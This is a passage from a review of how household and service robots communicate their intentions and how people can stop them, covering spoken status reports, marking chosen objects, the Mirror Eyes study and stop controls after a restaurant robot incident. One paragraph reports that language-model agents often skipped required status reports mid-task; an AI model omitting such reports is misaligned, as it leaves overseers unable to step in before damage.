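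The last policy, answering only when someone asks, interrupts nobody. Veloso (2017) gives example questions for a service robot, including "Why are you late?" and "What happened by the elevator?" *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes a software version, in which a spoken assistant answers questions about another program's progress by consulting the record of that program's work while the program keeps running. Answering on request is useful alongside the other policies but is a poor replacement for them, because a person who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to ask about it.

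### How much to say

In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) developed a method for describing one journey in many ways. They define verbalization as the process by which a robot converts its experience into language, and they vary its abstraction, locality and specificity. Abstraction is the vocabulary, which has four levels: map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; and named places such as "the kitchen". Locality is the part of the journey described, which can be all of it, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark. Specificity is the amount of detail, from a single overview to a phrase for every stretch of the route.

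Their program labels the route with places from the map, keeps only the part the listener cares about and divides that part into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then". For a trip between two offices on different floors, the detailed version with named places begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues for five more segments. A listener interested only in the distance covered on the seventh floor hears "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

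The same approach works for errands. Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended verbalization to a humanoid's work in a kitchen in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. These invented reports all describe the same event, a chair blocking the way to the counter.

| Listener | Abstraction, locality, specificity | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Distances and times, whole errand, every stretch | "Drove 3.1 metres in 9 seconds. Stopped 0.4 metres from an obstacle. Waited 20 seconds. Took a new route of 10 metres and reached the counter 31 seconds later." |
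| Care worker | Named places, kitchen only, summary | "A chair blocked the way to the counter, so the robot went round the table." |
| Resident waiting for the soda | Named places, whole errand, overview | "A chair was in the way. Your soda will be a minute late." |

Length matters more in speech than on a screen. Across 24 routes, Rosenthal and colleagues' detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and their overviews averaged 10 to 18. At 150 words a minute, a detailed narrative takes 22 to 42 seconds to say and an overview takes 4 to 7. The researchers did not test the reports on listeners. Their templates describe where the robot went and how long it took, but not why.

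People seem to value the reason for an action most. Wang, Calandra and Klös asked participants to rate the usefulness of six explanations of each surprising action from 1 to 5. Stating only the action scored 1.5, and stating the overall goal scored 1.6. Giving the key reason, such as that the robot cannot open the dishwasher with its hands full, scored 4.4. Adding an unnecessary further action lowered this to 4.1, and listing everything the robot currently took to be true lowered it to 3.9. These participants read at their own pace, so extra words may well lower ratings more in speech. *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* also found that its 366 participants, who were given the scenario of the cup just out of reach, wanted concise summaries and answers to only a few follow-up questions.

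A language model can write such reports without templates. Wang, Liang and colleagues built a system that summarises data from the robot's cameras, joints and planner, then writes a narration in one of three modes. Alert mode covers only what needs the user's attention, info mode gives a short account without numbers, and debug mode includes everything. The model also receives its earlier narrations so it can avoid repeating itself. In a study with 24 people, the narrations scored 4.5 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.1 for the next best method. When participants used recordings to work out when and why the robot had failed, they were faster with the narration than with video alone.

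That result supports using narration to diagnose a failure afterwards. Participants were studying a recording rather than glancing up from other work, and Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is slow enough to spoil the experience on a real robot. Speech adds to the delay, so the robot may already have picked up the can by the time it finishes saying "Reaching for the can."

### Before or after the action

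LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared early and late explanations of failure in *Reactive or Proactive?*. They showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to put a screw into a tray of parts. In one version, the robot tried, failed and said only that it could not complete its task. In another, it also named the action that had failed. In the third, it kept checking the conditions for success, such as whether the tray was within reach, and spoke as soon as one was no longer met.

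The early explanation helped viewers identify the cause. When the tray was too far away, 81% chose the right cause after the early explanation, 39% after the late one and 33% after the bare announcement. When the screw bin was empty, the figures were 63%, 38% and 24%. Of the 186 viewers, 127 preferred the early explanation, and it also received the highest trust ratings.

But the early explanation also gave a better reason, so the study can't separate timing from content. People easily confuse the two. Viewers rated the timing of the late explanation as more appropriate than that of the bare announcement (4.4 out of 7, against 3.8), although both came at the same moment. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) summarises clearer evidence from a study of automated vehicles, which compared explanations given seven seconds before an action, one second before and seven seconds after. People understood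 the earlier explanations better.

When the user could still prevent a mistake, the robot's timing should depend on how long the user needs to understand and stop it. "Taking the open can next to the laptop" is eight words, or about 3.2 seconds of speech. Suppose the robot starts the sentence as its arm starts to move, and the user understands the mistake as the sentence ends. With the invented times from the first section, deciding, saying "stop" and halting take another 2.1 seconds. The robot therefore halts at 5.3 seconds, before the gripper closes at 6.0, and the soda doesn't spill on the laptop. With the phone app, the robot halts at 6.5 seconds, which is too late to prevent the spill unless it speaks before it moves.

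The wording matters as much as the timing. "Getting your lemon soda" would reassure the user even if the arm were reaching for the wrong can. Instead of repeating the request, the robot has to describe the position or appearance of the can it has chosen.

A warning can come too early, because many problems go away. One participant in LeMasurier and colleagues' study thought a delay made sense if the robot was first trying to solve the problem itself.

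### A rule for what to say aloud

A reasonable rule is for the robot to speak when the user has to act, when something would surprise them, or when the time estimate changes, and to show routine steps only on the screen. Some parts of this rule have stronger support than others.

| What to say | When to say it | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem that the user must solve, with the reason | As soon as the robot knows that it needs help | Most people in Nukala and colleagues' study missed a silent robot; reasons helped LeMasurier and colleagues' viewers find the cause | A test with busy people and real failures |
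| The reason for a surprising action | Just before the action | Surprise predicted demand in Wang, Calandra and Klös's survey | Evidence from people who heard the robot instead of reading about it |
| The expected time, and any large change to it | At the start, then at the next gap in the user's work | Broz and colleagues for the content, Bailey and Konstan for the gap | A test with delays |
| Which object the robot has chosen, if there are similar ones | Before it reaches | Only the timing argument above | A direct test of spoken descriptions |
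| The result | When the task ends | The same missed arrivals | A comparison with leaving it out, since every version in Broz and colleagues' study included it |
| Routine steps | Only on request | Viewers in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* had less use for explanations of normal success | A comparison of full narration with silence for a busy user |

If something threatens harm, the robot should interrupt without waiting for the user to pause. For other messages, it needs a way to detect a pause. Banerjee and colleagues' software did this fairly well using cameras on the robot, at least in a small workshop.

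What counts as a surprise has to change as people get used to the robot. Wang, Calandra and Klös propose a simple method in which the robot keeps a list of the actions each user expects to come after the current one. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it, so the user hears each explanation once. Their survey did not test this method. Some people will still want more or less talk than the method provides. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for software assistants, treats this as a personal preference, with settings from reporting only the result to describing every action in a sentence.

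Ordinary software should decide when the robot speaks, even if a language model writes the words. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested whether language-model agents report their status when their instructions require it. In four of the models, compliance was 52 to 88 percentage points lower in the middle of a task than at the end, and letting the models reason first did not close the gap. These were software agents, but a robot's planner may be the same kind of model. Reports in the middle of a task matter because the user can still step in to prevent damage. A fixed trigger, such as ten seconds without progress, does not rely on the model to decide when to report.

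## Showing which object or place the robot has chosen

A robot that fetches the wrong can has often made the mistake before its arm moves. In robots that choose before they move, the software finds the cans in the camera image, picks one and then plans the reach. Until the arm moves, a wrong choice is only a box or an outline in an image and has done no harm. Many other errors, such as a can slipping out of the gripper, are not marked in the software beforehand.

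A layperson can also judge this error at a glance, since seeing that a light is shining on the wrong can requires no knowledge of motion planning. A robot may also choose the wrong place, for example by picking up the lemon soda and then setting it down on the laptop, and a mark on the laptop would show this mistake.

A mark is only useful if it comes from the data that steers the arm. If the display outlines the can that best matches the words "lemon soda", but the arm follows a separate estimate of where to go, the outline may be right while the reach is wrong. The simplest VLAs produce nothing for the display to outline, and one that draws a box before moving may still steer the arm somewhere else. Separate software should probably compare the gripper's path with the marked object and pause the arm if the gripper is heading elsewhere.

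### Marks on a screen and marks in the room

The cheapest method is to draw an outline around the object in the robot's camera picture and show it on a phone or on the robot's own screen. A robot that already detects objects needs little extra equipment for this.

The outline matters because a plain picture can leave the target unclear. In *Mirror Skin*, Wagmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked seven robotics and design experts about a related display, a live picture on the robot's body of the part of a person it was about to touch. The experts found the plain picture ambiguous, and all of them wanted the target highlighted. They preferred to remove the background when only the person mattered, but to blur it when surrounding objects mattered too. With two similar cans, the background is essential, because the laptop next to one may be the easiest way to tell which can the robot has chosen.

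The user still has to look at the screen and match the picture to the counter. If the robot faces the user, the can on the left of its picture is on the user's right.

A projector avoids this matching by projecting the mark onto the object itself. In an experiment by Andersen and colleagues, summarised in *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021), people made fewer errors with projection than with a text description or a monitor. According to *Projection Mapping Implementation* (2020), their task was to move and rotate a cube, and they also asked fewer questions with projection than with display screens.

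Sonawani, Zhou and Ben Amor (2023), in *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues*, tested a mark on the robot's next object. Each of 22 people sorted 12 of the 18 cubes on a table while a robot arm sorted the other six. A laptop showed who was to sort which cubes. In one version, a red half-disc lit up the robot's next cube for one second. In another, the projector showed an animated robot arm that moved one second ahead of the real one. A third version combined the two, and a fourth had no projection.

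On average, people finished 7.1 seconds after the robot without projection and 1.2 seconds after it with both signals. The half-disc alone shortened the average lag by 56%, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the animation alone made no significant difference. Participants also rated the work as 37% less mentally demanding and 48% less frustrating with both signals than without projection. The half-disc alone did not significantly reduce any of the six workload ratings.

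These results are about teamwork, and the experiment included no deliberate faults, so it can't show whether people would notice a light on the wrong cube. The lag is also a noisy measure, because it depends on when both the person and the robot finished, and the robot's speed varied at random.

Sonawani and colleagues used a webcam to find the cubes by their printed markers, which everyday objects such as soda cans don't have. The camera and projector were in different positions, so to make the light land on the right cube, the team first had to calibrate them against each other by projecting patterns onto a checkerboard. Bright daylight can wash out the projected mark, and the robot's arm can block the beam. But everyone in a care home lounge, including visitors without an app, can see the mark without wearing or holding anything.

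### Augmented-reality headsets

An augmented-reality (AR) headset draws graphics over the wearer's view of the room, such as a ring around a can, without shining light on the can itself.

In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) had 16 people hand a cube to a robot arm. An augmented reality headset showed a wireframe where the robot's software had located the cube, and a see-through gripper where the real one was going to move. In half of the handovers, the researchers shifted the software's estimate of the cube's position by about 10 cm and also rotated it. The gripper then headed for the wrong spot, and the person had to move the cube to meet it.

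| Failed handovers | Without graphics | With graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | 4 | 4 |
| Seeded error | 10 | 4 |

Each cell also contains 48 successful handovers, so with seeded errors, 10 of 58 attempts failed without the graphics and 4 of 52 failed with them. This favors the graphics, but numbers this small could differ by chance. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.94 with the graphics and 3.06 without, and understanding of the robot's goals averaged 4.50 with them and 3.59 without. Both differences in ratings were significant, so they are stronger evidence than the failure rates.

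Headsets can also preview a whole movement. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. People who simply watched the arm move, with a stop button in hand, were right 60% of the time. A preview on a monitor raised this to 66%, which was not a significant improvement, and a preview in a headset raised it to 76%. Everyone did the watching version first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Judging a path took 11.95 seconds with the headset and 19.39 with the monitor, a reduction of 38%. (The paper gives it as 62%.)

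An outline on a phone could still work despite the monitor's poor results. Participants using the monitor had to rotate a three-dimensional scene with a mouse to see whether a path was clear, which is much harder than recognising a can.

Knowing more about where a robot is does not always help people predict what it will do. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people AR glasses and another 15 a phone with the same information. Participants kept track of a four-legged robot as it moved through a cluttered room, while walking to the places it had marked. The researchers paused the task three times to ask questions. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses drew the robot's path on the floor, but people wearing them were not significantly better at predicting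 its next move or noticing hazards such as a remote-control car.

Eye tracking showed that people with glasses spent less time looking at the map, but spent much of the time they saved looking at the other graphics instead of the room. This may explain the result. A bright ring around a can might likewise distract the user from a child walking up to the arm.

Few people will put on a headset to do paperwork, and visitors won't have one. Some of Rosen and colleagues' participants also reported that the headset's graphics did not always line up with the robot. With two cans side by side, an error of a few centimetres would put the ring around the wrong one.

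### Pointing, gaze and motion that reveals its goal

A robot can also point or look at the object or place it has chosen. This requires only an arm or a movable head, and people already use both signals with each other, but neither is very precise.

Wagmann and colleagues used virtual reality to compare two ways a humanoid robot can show a target. Twelve people had to say, as quickly as they could, who was about to touch whom, and on which part of the arm. They were right 82% of the time and took 5.1 seconds when the robot used gestures and gaze, compared with 97% and 2.3 seconds when it stood still and its body displayed a picture of the target. All 12 said that the gestures made it hard to tell neighbouring body parts apart when the robot was the one reaching. Gestures would probably also make neighbouring cans hard to tell apart, though people may recognise their own arms in a picture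 more readily than a can.

Some researchers use augmented reality to add virtual pointing gestures to robots that cannot point well. *Augmented Reality Appendages for Robots* (Goktan, 2022) reviews that work and recommends choosing the gesture based on how visible and noticeable the target is and how far it is from the robot.

A robot can also show which object it has chosen by the way it reaches. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what people expect when they already know the goal, and it is usually short and direct. Legible motion lets people who don't know the goal work it out early, usually because the robot exaggerates its path. For example, an arm reaching for the can on the left might swing further left than it needs to.

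The distinction matters in the kitchen because the person at the table asked for lemon soda and will probably assume that the start of an ambiguous reach is towards it. If the robot has chosen the other can, an exaggerated swing towards that can would be harder to misread.

Legible motion works less well on a crowded counter. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robot arms reach for objects in stages and guess the target after each stage. People guessed well when five objects were spaced out in a row, but their guesses were significantly further from the target when 20 objects were crowded together. A new planning method that steered the arm around the other objects did better in the clutter than the best existing one. However, people were still unsure after the first stage of the reach, when stopping the robot would help most.

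Legible motion also takes time. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people steered a robot arm together with software that inferred which goal they wanted. Legible motion reduced their effort by 27%, because they could see earlier that the software had inferred the right goal and let it take over. But the average task took 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91. A robot that fetches things would take this extra time on every errand, even when it had chosen correctly.

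| Method | What it needs | Visible before the reach? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline on a camera image | Object detection and a screen | Yes | The user is not looking at the screen, or mixes up left and right |
| Projected light | A projector calibrated to the camera | Yes | Bright rooms, blocked beams |
| AR headset | A headset for each viewer, accurate alignment | Yes | Nobody is wearing one, or the graphics are out of line |
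| Pointing or gaze | An arm or a movable head | Yes | Objects close together |
| Legible motion | Control over the shape of the path | No | Clutter, and errands where speed matters |

All five fail when the user's back is turned. A sound or a short spoken description has to get their attention first.

### The Mirror Eyes experiment

The most important outcome here is whether people stop a wrong action sooner when they can see the robot's choice, but few experiments have measured it. *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) did so at the Honda Research Institute Europe. The robot has two arms and a movable head with a screen that shows a pair of cartoon-like eyes. The head and eyes turn towards whatever the robot is attending to. In the Mirror Eyes version, each pupil also shows a live, mirrored camera picture of that object or place, scaled to fit.

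Thirty-three participants each stood at a table and told the robot to put one of two objects, a purple spray can or a red ketchup bottle, on a red or a white plate. They had to watch the robot and say "stop" if it did anything wrong. Everyone did three trials with the mirrored picture and three with plain eyes, in random order. In each set of three, the robot carried out one request correctly, picked up the wrong object in another (an early fault) and put the right object on the wrong plate in the third (a late fault). The researchers caused the faults by instructing the robot's language model to misinterpret certain names, such as "white plate". They told participants nothing about the eyes.

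| Average result | Plain eyes | Mirror Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Time until "stop", early fault | 5.52 s | 4.66 s |
| Time until "stop", late fault | 15.76 s | 14.58 s |
| Awareness of the robot's information processing | 3.42 | 4.90 |
| Practical quality (−3 to 3) | 0.88 | 2.01 |
| Enjoyment and interest (−3 to 3) | 0.08 | 1.67 |
| Overall user experience (−3 to 3) | 0.48 | 1.84 |

The awareness score comes from six questions about how well people felt able to perceive, understand and predict the robot's information processing. That score and all three user-experience scores rose significantly. The comparison is fair because the head and eyes turned towards the target in both versions and only the picture differed.

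Participants said "stop" 0.86 seconds sooner for early faults and 1.18 seconds sooner for late ones. Even the smaller gain would have been just enough in the invented kitchen example, where the user with the phone app was 0.8 seconds too late to save the laptop. The measured times end when the participant says "stop", though, and the robot then puts down whatever it is holding before it comes to rest.

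The method would probably work less well in a home. The participants stood in front of the robot and knew they had to look for errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone doing paperwork would notice them. Most participants were students and researchers in engineering and the natural sciences. A purple can and a red bottle are also easy to tell apart, but two soda cans of the same shape might look identical in a pupil about 2.5 cm across.

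The averages stand, but the p-value for the effect of the eyes is unreliable. Each of the 33 people faced four seeded faults, two with each kind of eyes, which makes 132 possible stop times. The paper reports F(1,124) = 6.13, p < 0.05. With four combinations of eyes and fault, 124 residual degrees of freedom imply that the analysis used 128 stop times and treated them as independent. An analysis that accounted for the repeated measures would normally have had 32 residual degrees of freedom. If slow people were slow with both kinds of eyes, comparing each person with themselves might have given a lower p-value.

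Krüger and colleagues don't explain why the four times are missing. If they are missing because people missed the faults, that would matter more than a difference of a second. The paper also doesn't report how often people stopped the robot when it was acting correctly, so an increase in false stops could have gone unnoticed.

The most useful finding for a designer may be that most people made little use of the early warning. The robot looked at the wrong plate well before it moved towards it. One person stopped a late fault after 4.29 seconds, almost 10 seconds before the earliest stop with plain eyes. Most of the others appeared to notice the wrong plate in the robot's eyes but waited until the arm's movement confirmed it before they spoke.

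Waiting was reasonable, because a robot may look at a plate only to find out what is on the table. The robot's eyes showed what it was attending to, but not why. Krüger and colleagues expect people to speak up sooner with practice, but did not test this. A designer could also remove the doubt by using a mark, such as a coloured outline, only for the object that the robot has decided to take.

### Going ahead or asking first

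Once the robot has marked an object, it can go ahead unless someone objects, or wait until someone agrees. If it goes ahead, it treats silence as consent, even when the user is silent because they haven't looked up. Asking first is safer, but it interrupts the user, and the robot won't fetch the object if they don't answer. As a compromise, the robot can pause briefly before reaching for the object, but this helps only people who are watching.

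A rough calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Let *p* be the chance that the robot has chosen the wrong object, and *h* the cost of the resulting harm. Let *a* be the chance that the user catches the mistake if asked, *w* the chance that they catch it in time if the robot goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the question. The robot should ask if

*p × h × (a − w) > c*

In an invented example, the robot confuses similar cans one time in 20, a spill on the laptop takes up half an hour of the user's time, a question takes up 10 seconds, and the user catches 95% of mistakes when asked and 50% otherwise. The left side is 0.05 × 1,800 seconds × 0.45, or about 40 seconds, so the robot should ask. If both cans are closed and a mistake means only a second trip of one minute, the left side falls to 1.4 seconds and the robot should go ahead. It should also go ahead, even with the laptop nearby,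 if there is only one can and the chance of a mistake is one in a thousand.

The robot has to estimate *p*, its own chance of being wrong, and that estimate can be unreliable. A near-tie between two cans is a good warning of a possible mistake, but if the robot mishears an order as "melon soda", the melon soda matches perfectly and there is no such warning. It therefore makes sense for the robot to ask the user when a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the software's confidence is high.

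A user who answers "yes" may also be mistaken. In Rosen and colleagues' study, people wearing headsets could walk around a motionless arm and look at its planned path from different sides. They were still wrong about a quarter of the time, though they had been told to be quick as well as accurate. Recognising a can is easier, but someone who hears the same question every day may start to agree without looking. Asking "Shall I continue?" encourages that habit. Lighting up the can and asking "The open can next to the laptop?" at least gives the user something to check.

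The robot also has to make its choice unmistakable, which is difficult when the user controls it by looking at things. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) studied a system of this kind intended for people with severe motor disabilities. The user looks at a cup or a light switch, and the robot carries out the matching task by itself. In the hands-on study, 24 people without motor impairments tried it with a laboratory robot, while an experimenter secretly watched their gaze on a monitor and started each task.

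Two users were unsure whether the robot would cancel its task if they looked at something else while it was working. Another was afraid of triggering the wrong action by looking at the wrong object. Their doubts make sense, because a robot controlled by gaze can treat a glance as a command when the user is only looking around. Designers call these accidental selections the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold.

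The usual way to avoid selecting objects from stray glances is to set a dwell time, the minimum time a user must look at an object to select it. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues estimated that a threshold of 500 milliseconds would have registered about 70% of the selections. A shorter one would register more of them but also more stray glances. Small objects were the hardest. When people chose the piece of food, the recorded gaze missed it in 7 of 11 cases. Because errors are this common, the robot needs to show what it has selected, and the team plans to let users check the task before the robot starts.

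If users select objects by looking at them, they could confirm a wrong choice just by looking at the highlight to check it. Confirmation should therefore need a separate action, such as looking at a "yes" symbol away from the objects or pressing a switch. After that, the robot should ignore where the user looks until the task ends, and it should tell them so beforehand: "You can look away. I will carry on unless you cancel." The user must be able to operate the cancel control without being able to trigger it by a stray glance.

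## Providing stop controls that people can find and that meet the rules

In March 2026, a video from a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, showed how hard it can be to stop a robot even when the problem is obvious. According to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, a humanoid robot was dancing in the dining room when it came too close to diners and began slapping its hands against a table, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. An employee struggled to pull it away, and it kept marching in place even when two more helped hold it. It froze mid-dance when staff eventually deactivated it.

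The staff here noticed and understood the problem almost immediately and were willing to intervene, but acting on it took longer. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot carried on for another minute. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) describes one worker holding the robot from behind while trying to get into its control app, and all three workers ducking to avoid its hands. TechSpot also mentions a phone, whereas The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* mentions a remote control. Either one requires a free hand and a moment's attention, which are hard to spare while restraining a humanoid.

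### What is known about the incident

Accounts of the cause differ. An employee told the Mercury News, a local newspaper, that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", and ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) repeats this. According to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026), Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and was closer to the table than usual at a guest's request. These two accounts can both be true. Dunne, in *Viral clip shows robot smashing dishes at Haidilao Hot Pot*, reports that experts suspect a software glitch, but names none of them. It seems likelier that someone chose the wrong dance for a tight space, although this explanation comes entirely from the restaurant's side, and the company has an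 interest in saying that its robot worked properly.

The reports also differ on the date and the damage. Ngo, writing on 18 March, places the incident a few weeks earlier, while Dunne places it in the week of the report. Euronews (2026) describes the robot smashing plates, but an employee mentioned only a few spilled sauces.

It is also unclear what stop controls the robot had. eWeek cites an NBC News analyst, Joanna Stern, who said that the robot must have had a kill switch and that the staff couldn't use it at the time. This is a reasonable assumption about a commercial robot, but it doesn't identify a particular button. Some viewers asked why there was no big red button on its back, but their question doesn't show that the robot lacked one. The staff may have had a good control that they couldn't find or operate in time, or they may have had none within reach.

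### One humanoid's stop procedure

Dunne reports that the robot may have been a Lingxi X2 from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot, though nobody has confirmed this. Either way, the X2's user guide shows what stopping a humanoid can involve.

AgiBot puts the X2's emergency stop on the remote control, which is a PlayStation 5 game controller. When the operator presses L1, R1 and Create together, all the joints lose their force and the robot, which is 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, collapses to the floor. Pressing L2, R2 and Create instead makes it collapse more slowly, while L1, Create and the triangle make it wave its left arm. A trained operator can learn these combinations, but a waiter picking up the controller for the first time is very unlikely to guess them. AgiBot also warns that a controller with a low battery may fail to switch the robot's mode. The power button is on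 the battery at the robot's back and needs a short press, then a long one of about five seconds.

Holding an X2 doesn't stop it. While it walks, its software keeps it balanced against moderate pushes, and while it stands, it resists attempts to move its joints and returns to its posture. The software corrects for a waiter's grip as it does for other disturbances. If the restaurant's robot worked similarly, that would help explain why three people couldn't keep it still. AgiBot forbids people to intervene by hand while the robot is operating, but most people will try that first if they can't find the stop control.

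KTVU describes the robot as freezing in place at the end of the dance, whereas an X2 goes limp after an emergency stop. If it was an X2, the staff probably stopped it without the emergency stop, perhaps through the app.

### Five kinds of stop

People need a robot to do different things after it stops, depending on why they stopped it. A user may want to let someone past or may no longer want the soda, while a visitor may have seen the arm swing towards a child.

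| Kind of stop | What it does | How work starts again | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the task where it is | Someone tells the robot to continue | The user |
| Cancel | Ends the task through the robot's ordinary software | Someone gives it a new task | The user and the remote supervisor |
| Normal stop | Brings the whole robot to a complete, safe stop | Someone starts it again | Staff, for example before cleaning it |
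| Protective stop | Halts the motion when a safety sensor detects a hazard, such as a person too close to the arm | The hazard clears, and the robot or a person restarts the task | Everyone nearby, since nobody has to press anything |
| Emergency stop | Stops hazardous motion as quickly as possible | Someone resets the control, then starts the robot separately | Anyone who sees danger, including visitors |

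A pause and a protective stop can look the same from across the room, because either way the robot stands still with its task unfinished. The status display has to show which one it is, because a paused robot waits for its user, but after a protective stop the robot may start moving again as soon as a child in its path steps back.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, separates the normal stop from the emergency stop. Operators use a normal stop many times a day, so it should limit wear on the machinery and allow a quick restart. An emergency stop has to work even when the ordinary software has failed, so it stops the motion as directly as possible. If a robot has only an emergency stop, people will use it for routine halts, which can wear out the brakes. They may also get used to resetting it without checking why someone pressed it.

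The X2 shows the problem in an extreme form. Its emergency stop drops the robot on the floor, so AgiBot tells users to keep it for emergencies. A user who sees the arm going for the wrong can needs a milder control, or they have to choose between a wet laptop and a fallen robot. (The next section covers what a robot should do with its arm and its load after each kind of stop.)

The label on a control should match its effect. If a button in the app reads "Stop" but only cancels the task, someone may put a hand next to the arm while the robot is still driving back to its charger. "Cancel errand" would be more accurate. For the same reason, an app designer shouldn't draw a big red button for a command sent over ordinary Wi-Fi.

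### Physical buttons and phone apps

A physical button on the robot is the easiest control for a visitor to use, and anyone who has used an escalator or a treadmill has probably seen a similar one. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes the usual kind, which stops all the drive motors immediately when pressed and stays pressed until someone twists it clockwise. The button also sends its state to the robot's control board, from which a status display could read it.

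The weakness of a stop button on the robot is that someone has to walk up to it. The person at the kitchen table may need three of the six seconds before the spill just to stand up and cross the room, and may also have to reach past a moving arm. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* shows a push button on the rear of the company's four-legged RBQ robot and tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes. People following the robot can reach the rear button while staying out of its path, but someone it is walking towards would have to get round it first. A large service robot probably needs buttons on at least two sides, away from its arms.

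Users can also stop the RBQ from its app. An app works from farther away than any other control, even from another room or another city, and can show what the robot is doing next to the button. But the user has to find the phone, unlock it and open the right page, and the network has to deliver the command. The Haidilao video is the best available illustration of how badly this can go, though it shows only one incident. Fabian and von Stryk advise against relying on their control screen's software stop in critical situations, and that advice applies to phones as well.

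The app can reduce this delay by putting the cancel button on the phone's lock screen whenever a task is running and keeping it in the same place on every page. A small remote with a single stop button would be even quicker for someone who can keep it within reach, such as a care home resident with a wheelchair. The remote's battery and radio link can fail, so the robot should stop by itself if it loses contact with the remote.

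### The voice-stop test

Calling out "stop" is quick, leaves the hands free and works from across a room. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, added a spoken stop command to a small industrial robot arm. A speech-recognition service transcribes everything the microphone picks up. Ordinary commands reach the planner only if they end with the word "execute", but "stop" bypasses the planner and halts the arm until someone says "okay".

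Three people spoke a list of commands, and the speech recognition service recognised "stop" every time. The arm stopped after an average delay of 1.41 ± 0.14 seconds. Sangchai and colleagues conclude that such robots can operate without compromising hardware safety.

The test is far too small for that conclusion. The counts of correctly recognised words include only one "stop" for each of the three speakers. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a system that misses up to 71% of commands (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). It would take 299 attempts without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the system misses fewer than 1% of commands. The paper doesn't give the number of stops behind the average delay. It also reports no tests with background noise, with speakers at different distances, or with people who say "stop" in conversation without addressing the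 robot.

Even the 1.41-second delay is hard to use, because the paper doesn't state when timing began. In the kitchen example, the user starts to say the word at 4.2 seconds and finishes at 5.0, and the gripper closes at 6.0. If the delay includes the time spent saying the word, the arm halts at 5.6 seconds, soon enough to keep the soda from spilling on the laptop. If timing began when the word ended, the arm halts at 6.4 seconds, too late to prevent the spill.

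Using "okay" as the restart word is a bad idea in a home because people say it so often. Someone who has just stopped a robot is quite likely to say "Okay, what happened?", and the arm would then start moving while they were leaning in to look. An emergency stop should need one action to reset it and a separate one to restart the robot.

A home adds problems that a laboratory may not have. Someone on television may shout "stop". The user may have a speech impairment, or may shout something else, like "No!" or "Not that one!" A user who objects to an announcement such as "Taking the open can next to the laptop" will probably speak before it ends, so the robot has to pick out their voice over its own. Recognising a few stop words on the robot itself would at least remove the dependence on the network.

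If stopping is harmless and resuming is easy, false stops matter less than missed commands, so the system can react to anything that sounds like "stop". This favors connecting voice to a pause rather than to an emergency stop that makes a humanoid collapse.

### Gestures and touch

A raised palm works as a stop signal in a noisy restaurant and doesn't depend on a shared language. But the robot has to detect it, and during a reach its camera may be pointing at the counter or the back of its own arm. The robot may also mistake a wave to a friend for a command, much as a robot controlled by gaze can mistake a glance for a choice. The user can't tell whether the robot has detected the gesture until it stops.

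Touch is the most natural control for someone who is already next to the robot. An arm that halts when it meets resistance lets people stop it without finding a button, which would have suited the Haidilao staff, who grabbed the robot. This is harder with a robot that balances on two legs, because it has to push back against small disturbances to stay upright. The designer could have the software treat a sustained grip as a request to stand still, or fit a touch-sensitive handle. But touch requires the person to come within reach of the moving parts, so it can't be the only way to stop a dangerous motion.

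The entries for gesture and touch in this table rest on reasoning, not on tests.

| Control | Reach | Speed | Accidental use | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Arm's length | Fast once the person is there | Rare, if the button needs a firm press | The person is too far away or the arm is in between |
| Phone app | Anywhere with a connection | Slow unless the app is already open | Rare | Locked phone, flat battery, lost network, no account |
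| Voice | One room | Fast to say, slower to recognise | Common where people talk | Noise, unclear speech, unexpected words |
| Gesture | The camera's field of view | Fast if the robot is looking | Common where people wave or point | The camera is facing away or something blocks it |
| Touch | Arm's length | Fast once the person is there | Common in a crowd | The robot treats the touch as a push to resist |

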